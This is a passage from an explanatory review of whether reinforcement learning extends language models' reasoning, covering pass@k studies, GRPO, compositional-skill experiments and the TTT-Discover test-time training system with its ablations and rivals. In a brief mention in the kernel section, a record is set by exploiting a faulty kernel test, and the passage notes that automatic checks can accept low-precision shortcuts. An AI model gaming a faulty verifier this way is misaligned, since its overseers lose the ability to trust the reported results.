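A base model can get some answers right at large k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the RL-trained model for 23. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the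 RL-trained model. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results are consistent with it, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates some of the scores at large k but probably doesn't explain why the curves cross.

Distillation, in which a model learns by next-token prediction from a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. The experiment shows that the small model could learn new methods from a teacher, but it doesn't show where the teacher got them, because DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale RL.

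### Why a problem that is never solved teaches nothing

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a refinement of the simple rule in the first section. For each problem, GRPO draws a group of attempts and computes an "advantage" for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so a single rare success has a strong effect.

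As with the simple rule, if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero. (In practice, programs add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it most needs new methods.

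The group size, meaning the number of attempts sampled per problem, roughly limits how rare a success RL can learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. At one success in a billion attempts, both groups are too small to be useful.

This explains why plain RL tends to stay near its base model, but it doesn't prove that RL has to. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from problems it can solve may raise its chances on one that it can't. Conversely, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even though some attempts at them earn a reward.

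### Training for longer

ProRL, a method from Nvidia, was an early attempt to show that RL could take a model beyond its base model if it ran for long enough. It trains a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep the model from settling too early on a few approaches, ProRL skips problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It also penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model and replaces that copy from time to time. Its developers reported that the trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed even when sampled many times.

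*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) checked this with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of ProRL's developers took part in the study. The trained model kept an advantage on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a hard graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

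Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a solution that turns up once in 5,000 attempts may appear in one test and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses. The starting model's developers had already distilled it from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model, and RL may have had less to add.

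ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued the training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. Further training with 16 attempts made them worse. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits of RL are limits of a particular training recipe. It supports their argument that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and that larger groups are less likely to fail entirely. However, better benchmark scores alone don't show that a model can solve problems that were out of its reach before.

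*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that both sides are right about different stages of training. In its account, RL first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and prolonged training then widens that range. Wu and colleagues found a different order on two benchmarks, where the range widened partway through training but ended narrower than it began.

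### Tasks that the starting model never solves

Base models can solve most problems on ordinary mathematics benchmarks when given many attempts (large k), which leaves little room for new abilities to show. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead built tasks that their starting model could not do. They based one set on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the model's training text.

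In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. The starting model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. That is at least 12,800 failures across the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Sun and colleagues made no progress with ordinary pass/fail RL. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model learned from this reward, but its progress levelled off after about 100 steps, when it still produced almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

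This is strong evidence that RL can take a model from almost no success to reliable success without anyone showing it a solution. But on a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases the model passed rose a little and then stalled, and it never produced a complete solution.

Researchers have found several ways to get RL started on problems that a model never solves:

- Graded rewards give partial credit, as in the Manufactoria experiment. TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model on a single open problem, uses them.
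- Easier variants let a model earn its first rewards on simpler versions of the same task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model learned a path-finding task it had never solved once the training set also contained easier instances. AlphaProof, which learns from a proof checker, trains on variants of its target problem.
- Curricula put the training problems in a helpful order. The choice of stepping stones matters as much as their difficulty: Sun and colleagues found that practice on matching colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while equally hard practice on treating colours as binary numbers did not.
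- Partial or earlier solutions can be reused. In a reverse curriculum, the model starts near the end of a known solution and has to finish it, and later rounds move the starting point back towards the beginning. Experience replay stores the model's own past successes and puts them back into training. In the Manufactoria experiment, replay brought the sudden jump forward but slowed the final improvement.

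A teacher can also supply a few worked examples. Cai and colleagues tested this in 2026 on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 attempts per problem and chose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's written reasoning for those problems, then ran ordinary RL. On three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem on all 256 attempts, and the models trained with the new method solved 226 of these. They also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

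The average result for plain RL combines large gains and large losses. On AIME 2025, plain RL raised one Qwen3 model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a better result than the teacher-assisted method's. On MATH500, it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Any general conclusion about whether plain RL widens or narrows a model's range therefore depends heavily on which models and benchmarks were tested.

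Two of these techniques are hard to apply to open problems. A reverse curriculum needs a known solution, and worked examples need a teacher who can solve problems of that difficulty. Graded rewards, easier variants and replay of the system's own work require neither.

### Combining skills

A new ability may be a new combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine abilities this way. They wrote 25 simple functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A Llama model with 8 billion weights first learned what each function does. It then had to work out the results of nested expressions, seeing only the functions' names and the input string. If func_a removes vowels and func_b reverses a string, func_b(func_a("planet"))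 is "tnlp".

The reward depended only on the final answer. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on expressions with three functions stayed near zero. RL that included expressions with two functions raised accuracy on three-function expressions from 5% to around 30%, and on four-function expressions from 1% to 15%, although training never included expressions that long. The test expressions also used functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

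For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the same two-function problems with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's correct attempts and trains on them by next-token prediction. The model never scored above 2.6% on expressions with three functions.

The pass@k curves are the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues. On easy expressions, the gap between the two models closed as k grew, as in the earlier study. On expressions with five functions, it widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide such gains because the starting model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts.

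Other studies disagree about whether a model must train on combined problems to learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills made models good at each one, but that they mostly failed when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training. But Sun and colleagues found that a model that had practised separate features of a bouncing-ball simulation wrote correct programs for new combinations 60% to 70% of the time. They suggest that joining two pieces of code is easier than joining two mathematical strategies. The same model solved almost no problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution, which a hard open problem may well need.

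*Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to solve problems with three to five parts through RL if they had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve at all. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, but the difficulty of the starting problems may explain the difference. Their RL began with two-function expressions, which a model can sometimes get right by chance or with partial skill. RL that begins with three to five parts may produce only groups of failed attempts, which teach the model nothing.

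*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills could leave a model unable to combine them.

In the most closely controlled experiment of 2026, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols, so they knew all of its training data (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026). The language's rules replace short strings with single symbols. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can shrink to "bc" and then to "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on harder problems.

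Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL on the three easier levels, it solved problems at both hard levels within 16 attempts. It did so by discovering valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in its training text, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The reward did not depend on the intermediate steps, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that RL increasingly favoured valid shortcuts, while rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid ones. GRPO, the RL algorithm used, learns from failures as well as successes, so it can discourage a bad step that occasionally appears in successful attempts.

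RL could still compress chains of reductions into shortcuts only if the model had seen such chains in earlier training. When that training contained reductions mostly as isolated steps, RL never reliably found the shortcuts, even if the total number of reductions was about the same as in a version that succeeded.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits. In 7 of 9 test circuits, the model also correctly applied one type of shortcut that no one had demonstrated and that the RL problems had not required. In both experiments, though, the hard problems were hard because of the limit on length. With a higher limit, the original models might have solved some of them the slow way, so the new ability was partly greater efficiency.

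Taken together, the 2026 studies suggest that RL can add abilities if the developer arranges the right conditions. The model needs the component skills, some experience of using them in sequence, and training problems that it solves at least occasionally.

### When a solution counts as already there

Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible finite text a probability above zero. A defender of the first view could therefore reply that the base model must have given the new solutions some probability, however small. But by that standard, the base model already "contains" every proof, valid or invalid, that fits within its length limit.

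If a base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt, it can't solve the problem for practical purposes. An even chance of seeing a correct solution takes about 690 million attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is nearly 7 trillion tokens, or roughly $700 million at the rate Anthropic paid for its attack on AES. The verifier would also have to judge every attempt, and even with a very low rate of false acceptance, it would accept many wrong solutions along with the correct one.

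If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, by contrast, best-of-N would have an even chance of finding the solution for about $700, and RL would mainly save money. The boundary between the two cases depends on the price of computing, so claims about what RL adds should state the number of attempts.

For long solutions, making existing steps more frequent can have the same effect as adding a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model chooses each step correctly one time in three. It completes the whole proof about once in 3.5 billion attempts. If RL raises the chance at each step to two in three, the model completes the proof about once in 3,300 attempts. Doubling the chance of each step makes the full proof about a million times more likely. The two sides could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether RL took the model beyond its base model.

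### From small models to frontier training

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion weights, and many have 8 billion or fewer. The results show no clear trend with size. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, one model with 14 billion weights gained 8 questions, another gained 16, and each lost 23, so both changed much less than ProRL's 1.5-billion-weight model. But different developers trained these models with different methods, and the larger starting models already solved a greater share of the questions.

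*Composition-RL* (2026) compared training on single problems with training on pairs of problems joined together, at four sizes. The joined pairs gave higher accuracy on chains of three problems in every case:

| Model size (billions of weights) | RL on single problems | RL on joined pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

The benefit of combined problems therefore persists at 30 billion weights. These figures are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

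Either outcome is plausible in frontier models. A larger base model has more component skills for RL to combine, but it also solves more problems without RL, which leaves less to gain on any fixed benchmark. Frontier developers can draw more attempts per problem and build better curricula than most academic groups can afford, and the small experiments suggest both make a large difference. A direct test would require both the base model and the finished one, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

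## TTT-Discover: training a model on one open problem

TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training) trains a language model on a single open problem while the model is trying to solve it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to nine problems in mathematics, programming and biology. For eight of them, it also reports how the same model did with the same number of attempts but no training on the problem. This comparison is the most direct public test of what RL on an open problem adds.

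TTT-Discover mainly used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI had already trained it with RL, so the comparison measures only what further RL on the problem itself adds.

### Aiming for the best attempt

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as finding a solution s whose score, R(s), is higher than r, the best score anyone has reached. A larger margin makes the discovery more significant, but even an improvement in the eighth decimal place counts. A computer can apply this definition only after people have established that R measures what they care about and that r is the record.

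Ordinary RL maximizes the average reward. That suits a model that will answer many people's questions, but on an open problem only the best attempt matters, and nobody needs the model afterwards. Suppose the record is 2.0, and one policy scores 1.9 every time, while another scores 0 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 2.1 in the other. The first has the higher average, 1.9 against 0.0021, but never breaks the record. The second breaks it about 26 times in 25,600 attempts.

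An average also hardly distinguishes a record from a near miss. If the fastest known program for a task takes 2,000 microseconds, cutting that to 1,900 may require a new idea, yet the two programs earn almost the same reward.

### Fifty rounds of search and training

TTT-Discover keeps a buffer of past solutions, which starts with an empty, random or simple one. It then repeats the same steps 50 times:

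1. The program chooses eight starting solutions from the buffer.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each of them, 512 in all. An attempt consists of written reasoning followed by code.
3. The program runs the code and scores the result, giving zero to anything invalid.
4. It adds the best two results from each starting solution to the buffer, which holds about 1,000 solutions.
5. It makes one training update using all 512 attempts. The update changes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, a technique called LoRA.

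A full run makes 25,600 attempts at an average of 19,000 tokens each, or nearly 500 million tokens in total, and costs about $500. AlphaEvolve also asked a model to improve stored solutions, but it had no equivalent of the fifth step.

The rule for choosing starting solutions comes from AlphaZero, the game-playing program that AlphaTensor adapted. It is a version of a formula called PUCT:

score(s) = Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

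Q(s) is the best reward earned by any attempt starting from s. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. T is the number of starting points used so far, and n(s) is how many of them were s or one of its descendants. The second term therefore favours good solutions that the model has rarely tried to improve, and c, scaled to the range of rewards in the buffer, sets the weight of that term.

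AlphaZero used the average result for Q, whereas TTT-Discover uses the maximum. Suppose four attempts from one solution score 0, 0, 0 and 5, and four from another score 3 each. The maximum favours the first solution, even though its average is lower. A move that usually loses a game is bad, but a starting point that usually fails may still be the best route to a record. To keep some variety, TTT-Discover never picks a solution together with its ancestor or descendant in the same round.

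### The entropic objective

The training update has the same preference for the best result. Instead of the average reward, it maximizes the entropic objective

J = log E[exp(βR)],

where E is the average over the model's attempts and β sets how strongly the highest rewards dominate. When β is close to zero, maximizing J is nearly the same as maximizing the average reward. As β grows, J depends more and more on the single best attempt. The gradient gives each attempt a weight

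w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)],

and these weights average 1, so an attempt's advantage is w − 1.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β = 2, then exp(βR) is 7.39 for each of the first three and 54.60 for the last, with an average of 19.19. Dividing by this average gives weights of 0.385 for each of the first three and 2.845 for the last. Ordinary RL instead subtracts the average reward, 1.25, from each reward. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a set of rewards that includes a middling one.

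| Rewards | Advantages in ordinary RL | Advantages with the entropic objective (β = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 | −0.615, −0.615, −0.615, +1.845 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | −0.75, −0.75, +0.25, +1.25 | −0.94, −0.94, −0.54, +2.41 |

In the first row, the entropic objective makes the update about 2.5 times larger but doesn't change its direction, because there are only two different rewards. In the second row, ordinary RL makes the attempt that scored 1 more likely because it beat the average, whereas the entropic objective makes it less likely because another attempt did much better.

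The actual program compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. For the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 2, this raises the best attempt's advantage to 6.39, while the other three each get −0.68.

A fixed β works badly because rewards near a record are almost equal. On the minimum overlap problem, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the bound. AlphaEvolve's record and TTT-Discover's later one would get rewards of about 2.6252 and 2.6255, and with β = 2 their weights would differ by less than 0.1%. The program therefore chooses a new β for each group of 64 attempts. It raises β until the KL divergence of the weights from uniform reaches ln 2, the same divergence as ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally. For the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 2, this gives a β of about 2.6.

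A last term, the KL penalty, keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. It subtracts λ log(π/π₀) from each advantage, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the attempt. With λ at its usual value of 0.1, if an attempt has become ten times more likely, its advantage falls by about 0.23.

### Why a list of heights proves a bound

In 1955 Paul Erdős asked about splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. For n = 2, the split A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice. The split A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} gives −2, −1, 1 and 2 once each, and no split can do better.

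M(n) is the smallest possible value of this largest count, and M(n)/n approaches a constant as n grows. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but describing a good way to split very large ranges proves an upper bound.

A step function is such a description. Divide the range into m equal stretches and give each a height hᵢ between 0 and 1, the share of its numbers that go into A. The heights must average one half. A result of Swinnerton-Dyer then implies that the constant is at most

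(2/m) · maxₖ Σᵢ hᵢ(1 − hᵢ₊ₖ),

where the sum leaves out any stretch that falls outside the range.

Three steps with heights 0.35, 0.8 and 0.35 already give a decent bound. With no shift, the sum is 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.615. Shifting by one stretch gives 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.59, and shifting by two gives 0.2275. Negative shifts repeat these values because the heights are symmetric. The largest sum is 0.615, so the constant is at most 2/3 × 0.615 = 0.41. *Erdős minimum overlap constant* lists bounds of 5/12 (about 0.417) and 0.4 for 1956.

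TTT-Discover's function has 600 steps, so checking it means computing 1,199 such sums. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome who reviewed the results, called the verification straightforward.

The same method cannot show that a bound is the best possible, because that would require a proof about every possible function. The best lower bound, 0.379005, comes from such a proof.

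### Six records in nine problems

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted, so they did not leave out any failures. The table compares most of their results with the best earlier ones and with best-of-25,600, in which the frozen model made as many independent attempts as TTT-Discover.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
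| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50286 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel on an MI300X chip (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
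| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher is better) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On the minimum overlap problem, AlphaEvolve had improved on the best human bound by 0.000003. TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 0.000048, sixteen times as much, and closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds. TTT-Discover's function is asymmetric and has more steps than AlphaEvolve's, which was symmetric and had 95. Part of the gain may come from the extra steps, since they leave more room for adjustment.

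The autocorrelation problems concern how flat an autoconvolution can be. If f is a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, its autoconvolution f∗f is the distribution of the sum of two independent draws from f. The first problem is to make the peak of f∗f as low as possible. A uniform f gives a triangle with a peak of 2, and the best human construction had a peak of 1.50973. As with minimum overlap, any particular f proves an upper bound, in this case on the lowest possible peak. The second problem is to make f∗f as close to constant as possible, measured by a ratio that would be 1 for a perfectly flat function. TTT-Discover set a record on the first problem, using a step function with 30,000 steps, but fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second.

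For the first record, the model used gradient methods to lower the bound to about 1.510. It then switched mainly to linear programming, following ideas that Matolcsi and Vinuesa had published in 2010, and reached about 1.504. It made the final gains by concentrating on the places where f∗f was already close to its peak. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that they never intervened in the optimization, whereas AlphaEvolve's users had suggested some methods to it.

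A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The programming community GPU MODE had held a competition to speed up TriMul, an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. TTT-Discover's kernels beat the best human entries on four types of chip, although the reward had measured speed only on the H100. On the A100, they ran in half the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say every improvement was more than 15%, but their own figures show a 12% reduction in running time on the B200.

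The competition's organizers reviewed the TriMul kernels. They found the strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed, mainly because it merged more operations and so moved less data through memory. They also warned that the kernels store intermediate values at low precision, which stays within the competition's tolerances but could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The automatic check only compares a kernel's outputs with those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. Other researchers have set a record by exploiting a faulty kernel test.

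The second kernel problem was MLA, which speeds up part of a language model. TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry on any of three test machines. The team had trained on a different chip because they could not rent enough of the right chips.

The two AtCoder problems came from past contests with hundreds of participants, and TTT-Discover's programs would have won both. In the geometry contest, the margin was only 0.01%, and the search started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. In the scheduling contest, TTT-Discover started from scratch and narrowly beat an AI agent that had already outscored every human. On a circle-packing problem, a version using the much smaller Qwen3-8B model only matched the best known arrangements.

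The denoising result is harder to interpret. Biologists can measure which genes are active in a single cell, but the counts are noisy. The benchmark hides some of the measured molecules and scores how well an algorithm predicts them. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, a widely used algorithm, and added steps that directly optimize the benchmark's metric. The resulting program also did better on two datasets not used in training. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed it, called the change simple and sensible but cautioned that better scores on such metrics may not always lead to new biological insight. He recommended testing it on real biological tasks, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a similar disclaimer.

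### What the same model did without training

The frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve on minimum overlap. Its best attempt reached 0.380906, a little over a third of the way from AlphaEvolve's bound to TTT-Discover's. Taking 25,600 independent attempts from gpt-oss-120b, with no training, would therefore have set a record in January 2026. Breaking the old record on this problem is not evidence that RL was needed, although RL found a better bound.

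On the TriMul kernel, the frozen model's best H100 kernel took 5,390 microseconds, more than four times as long as TTT-Discover's and slower than all of the top five human entries. The frozen model probably came closer on minimum overlap because there it writes an optimization program that can run for ten minutes, so one good program does a great deal of searching by itself. On TriMul, the code is the solution, and a fast kernel combines many improvements that a model is unlikely to get right all at once.

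Best-of-25,600 is an incomplete control because it neither trains the model nor reuses earlier solutions as starting points, and TTT-Discover does both. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time. They used the TriMul kernel on the H100 and gave every version the same number of attempts. They measured the times on their own equipment, so these differ slightly from the competition's.

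| Training | Starting points | Best time (microseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropic, adjusted β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Mostly the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

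Most of the improvement came from reusing earlier solutions, which cut the best time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds with the model frozen. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing, even with the entropic objective. With reuse, training cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human. This gain depended on the objective, since ordinary RL on the average reward improved on the frozen model by only 4%.

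These ablations cover one problem, apparently with one run per version, so some of the smaller differences could be due to luck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

On the mathematical problems, the TTT-Discover paper's only search that reused solutions without training the model was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. With gpt-oss-120b and 25,600 attempts, it reached 0.380965 on minimum overlap, 1.50719 on the first autocorrelation bound and 0.9449 on the second, but its prompts grew so long that the model had no room to finish many attempts. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran a closer control, using TTT-Discover's own search without the training. It reached 0.380945, 1.505966 and 0.9537, all worse than TTT-Discover's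 results. On minimum overlap, both searches without training also did worse than independent attempts, which reached 0.380906, so either reusing solutions didn't help on that problem or both runs were unlucky.

TTT-Discover also needs more computation per attempt than a frozen model, because it trains the model as well. On the minimum overlap problem with Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured about six times as much computation for TTT-Discover as for their own system, which makes the same number of attempts with a frozen model. If computing power is the limit, a fair comparison would let the frozen model make several times as many attempts.

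### ThetaEvolve

Two months before TTT-Discover, *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combined search and training in a similar way. It stores up to 10,000 programs and has a language model edit them, much as AlphaEvolve does. It trains the model with GRPO instead of TTT-Discover's entropic objective. The main model had 8 billion weights.

Every comparison was run three times, so the evidence is more reliable than a single record. The table gives the average of each run's best score. The frozen version made about 51,000 attempts and the trained version about 33,000.

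| Problem | Trained | Frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9444 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.5210 | 1.5491 |
| Largest determinant of a 29×29 matrix of ±1s (higher is better) | 0.5696 | 0.5515 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |

The trained version did better on all four problems. Three further experiments with a 1.5-billion-weight model help explain why. When every attempt had to start from the same initial program, RL did worse than the frozen model with reuse, which agrees with TTT-Discover's ablations. RL also brought no benefit when the reward depended only on formatting the edit properly, so the gain did not come just from learning the format. After training on circle packing, the model did better than the original even with its weights frozen again, both on circle packing and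 on other problems, so training had evidently taught it something general about improving programs.

Wang and colleagues also reported a record on the first autocorrelation problem with their system, ThetaEvolve, but the result depended heavily on AlphaEvolve. When ThetaEvolve started from the initial program and prompt that AlphaEvolve's users had published, it reached 1.5068, which beat the human record but not AlphaEvolve's 1.50316. When it started from AlphaEvolve's finished construction, it made small changes that lowered the bound to 1.50313. TTT-Discover started from random functions, so its bound is better evidence of discovery.

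A scoring rule can also easily fail to match the intended problem. The TTT-Discover researchers used a rule for circle packing that allowed circles to overlap by up to a millionth, so they had to shrink the circles slightly before claiming a valid packing. They also found and corrected several errors in AlphaEvolve's published scoring code for the third autocorrelation problem, which meant they could no longer compare their bounds directly with AlphaEvolve's.

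### Reruns and a frozen rival

In October 2026, two groups published new tests of the method. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, reran TTT-Discover and several frozen searches with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights, again averaging three runs. On the five mathematical problems other than circle packing, the trained model beat best-of-25,600 at both sizes, but its lead over the best frozen search was much smaller. For example, with the 8-billion-weight model, TTT-Discover averaged 0.380995 on minimum overlap and a copy of AlphaEvolve averaged 0.381002.

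Searches that kept the model frozen sometimes did better than TTT-Discover. SimpleTES, which refines many solutions in parallel, did so on the determinant problem with the 14-billion-weight model and on denoising with the 8-billion-weight one. With Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover's average results matched the figure Yuksekgonul and colleagues originally reported for circle packing, but were slightly worse than their figures for minimum overlap and the first two autocorrelation problems. The original results may have come from better-than-average runs, or the two implementations may differ.

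Feng and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own addition. They suspected that the entropic objective makes the model drop promising ideas too early because it weights the highest rewards so heavily. Their system, CURIO, trains a small second network to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token. When the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, the policy update adds a term that grows with the prediction error. This encourages the model to explore less familiar directions.

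CURIO outperformed TTT-Discover on those five problems at every model size. The largest gain was on the determinant problem with a 235-billion-weight model, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. On minimum overlap, the same model averaged 0.380880, close to TTT-Discover's original record. Feng and colleagues do not report how much the three runs varied and caution that a difference between averages doesn't establish statistical significance.

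Liu and colleagues made the more serious challenge. They kept TTT-Discover's search but froze the model and gave it a written memory. Every few rounds, the model reviews its recent attempts and writes one set of notes on practical lessons, such as the causes of invalid results, and a second set on ideas that improved a score. Before half of the new attempts, the model picks an idea from the second set and writes instructions for applying it to the current solution.

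With gpt-oss-120b, this memory system beat TTT-Discover's published results on all three problems they tried:

| Problem | Frozen, no memory | TTT-Discover | Frozen, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |

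In tests with Qwen3-8B, it also used 83% to 85% less computation than training did. Combining memory with training produced worse results than memory alone on both problems tested.

The comparison isn't fully even, because Liu and colleagues took TTT-Discover's figures from the original publication instead of rerunning it, and the 25,600 attempts don't include the calls that maintain the memory. They also tested only mathematical constructions, not the kernels, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the largest benefit from training. Still, a frozen model has now produced a better minimum overlap bound than the trained one. Both systems learn from earlier attempts on the same problem. On these problems at least, written notes seem to work as well for this as changes to the weights, and they are easier for people to read.

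### How long the records lasted

TTT-Discover's minimum overlap record lasted about two months. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open platform where AI agents work on open problems and share partial results. Two of its four creators had worked on TTT-Discover. The bound fell to 0.380871 in March 2026, according to Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026), and the memory system reached 0.380862 in October.

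The record for the first autocorrelation inequality fell by much less, from 1.50286290 to 1.50286286, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena-new-SOTA*. This improvement counts as a discovery under Yuksekgonul and colleagues' definition but is unlikely to interest many mathematicians. The memory system then lowered the bound to 1.502745.

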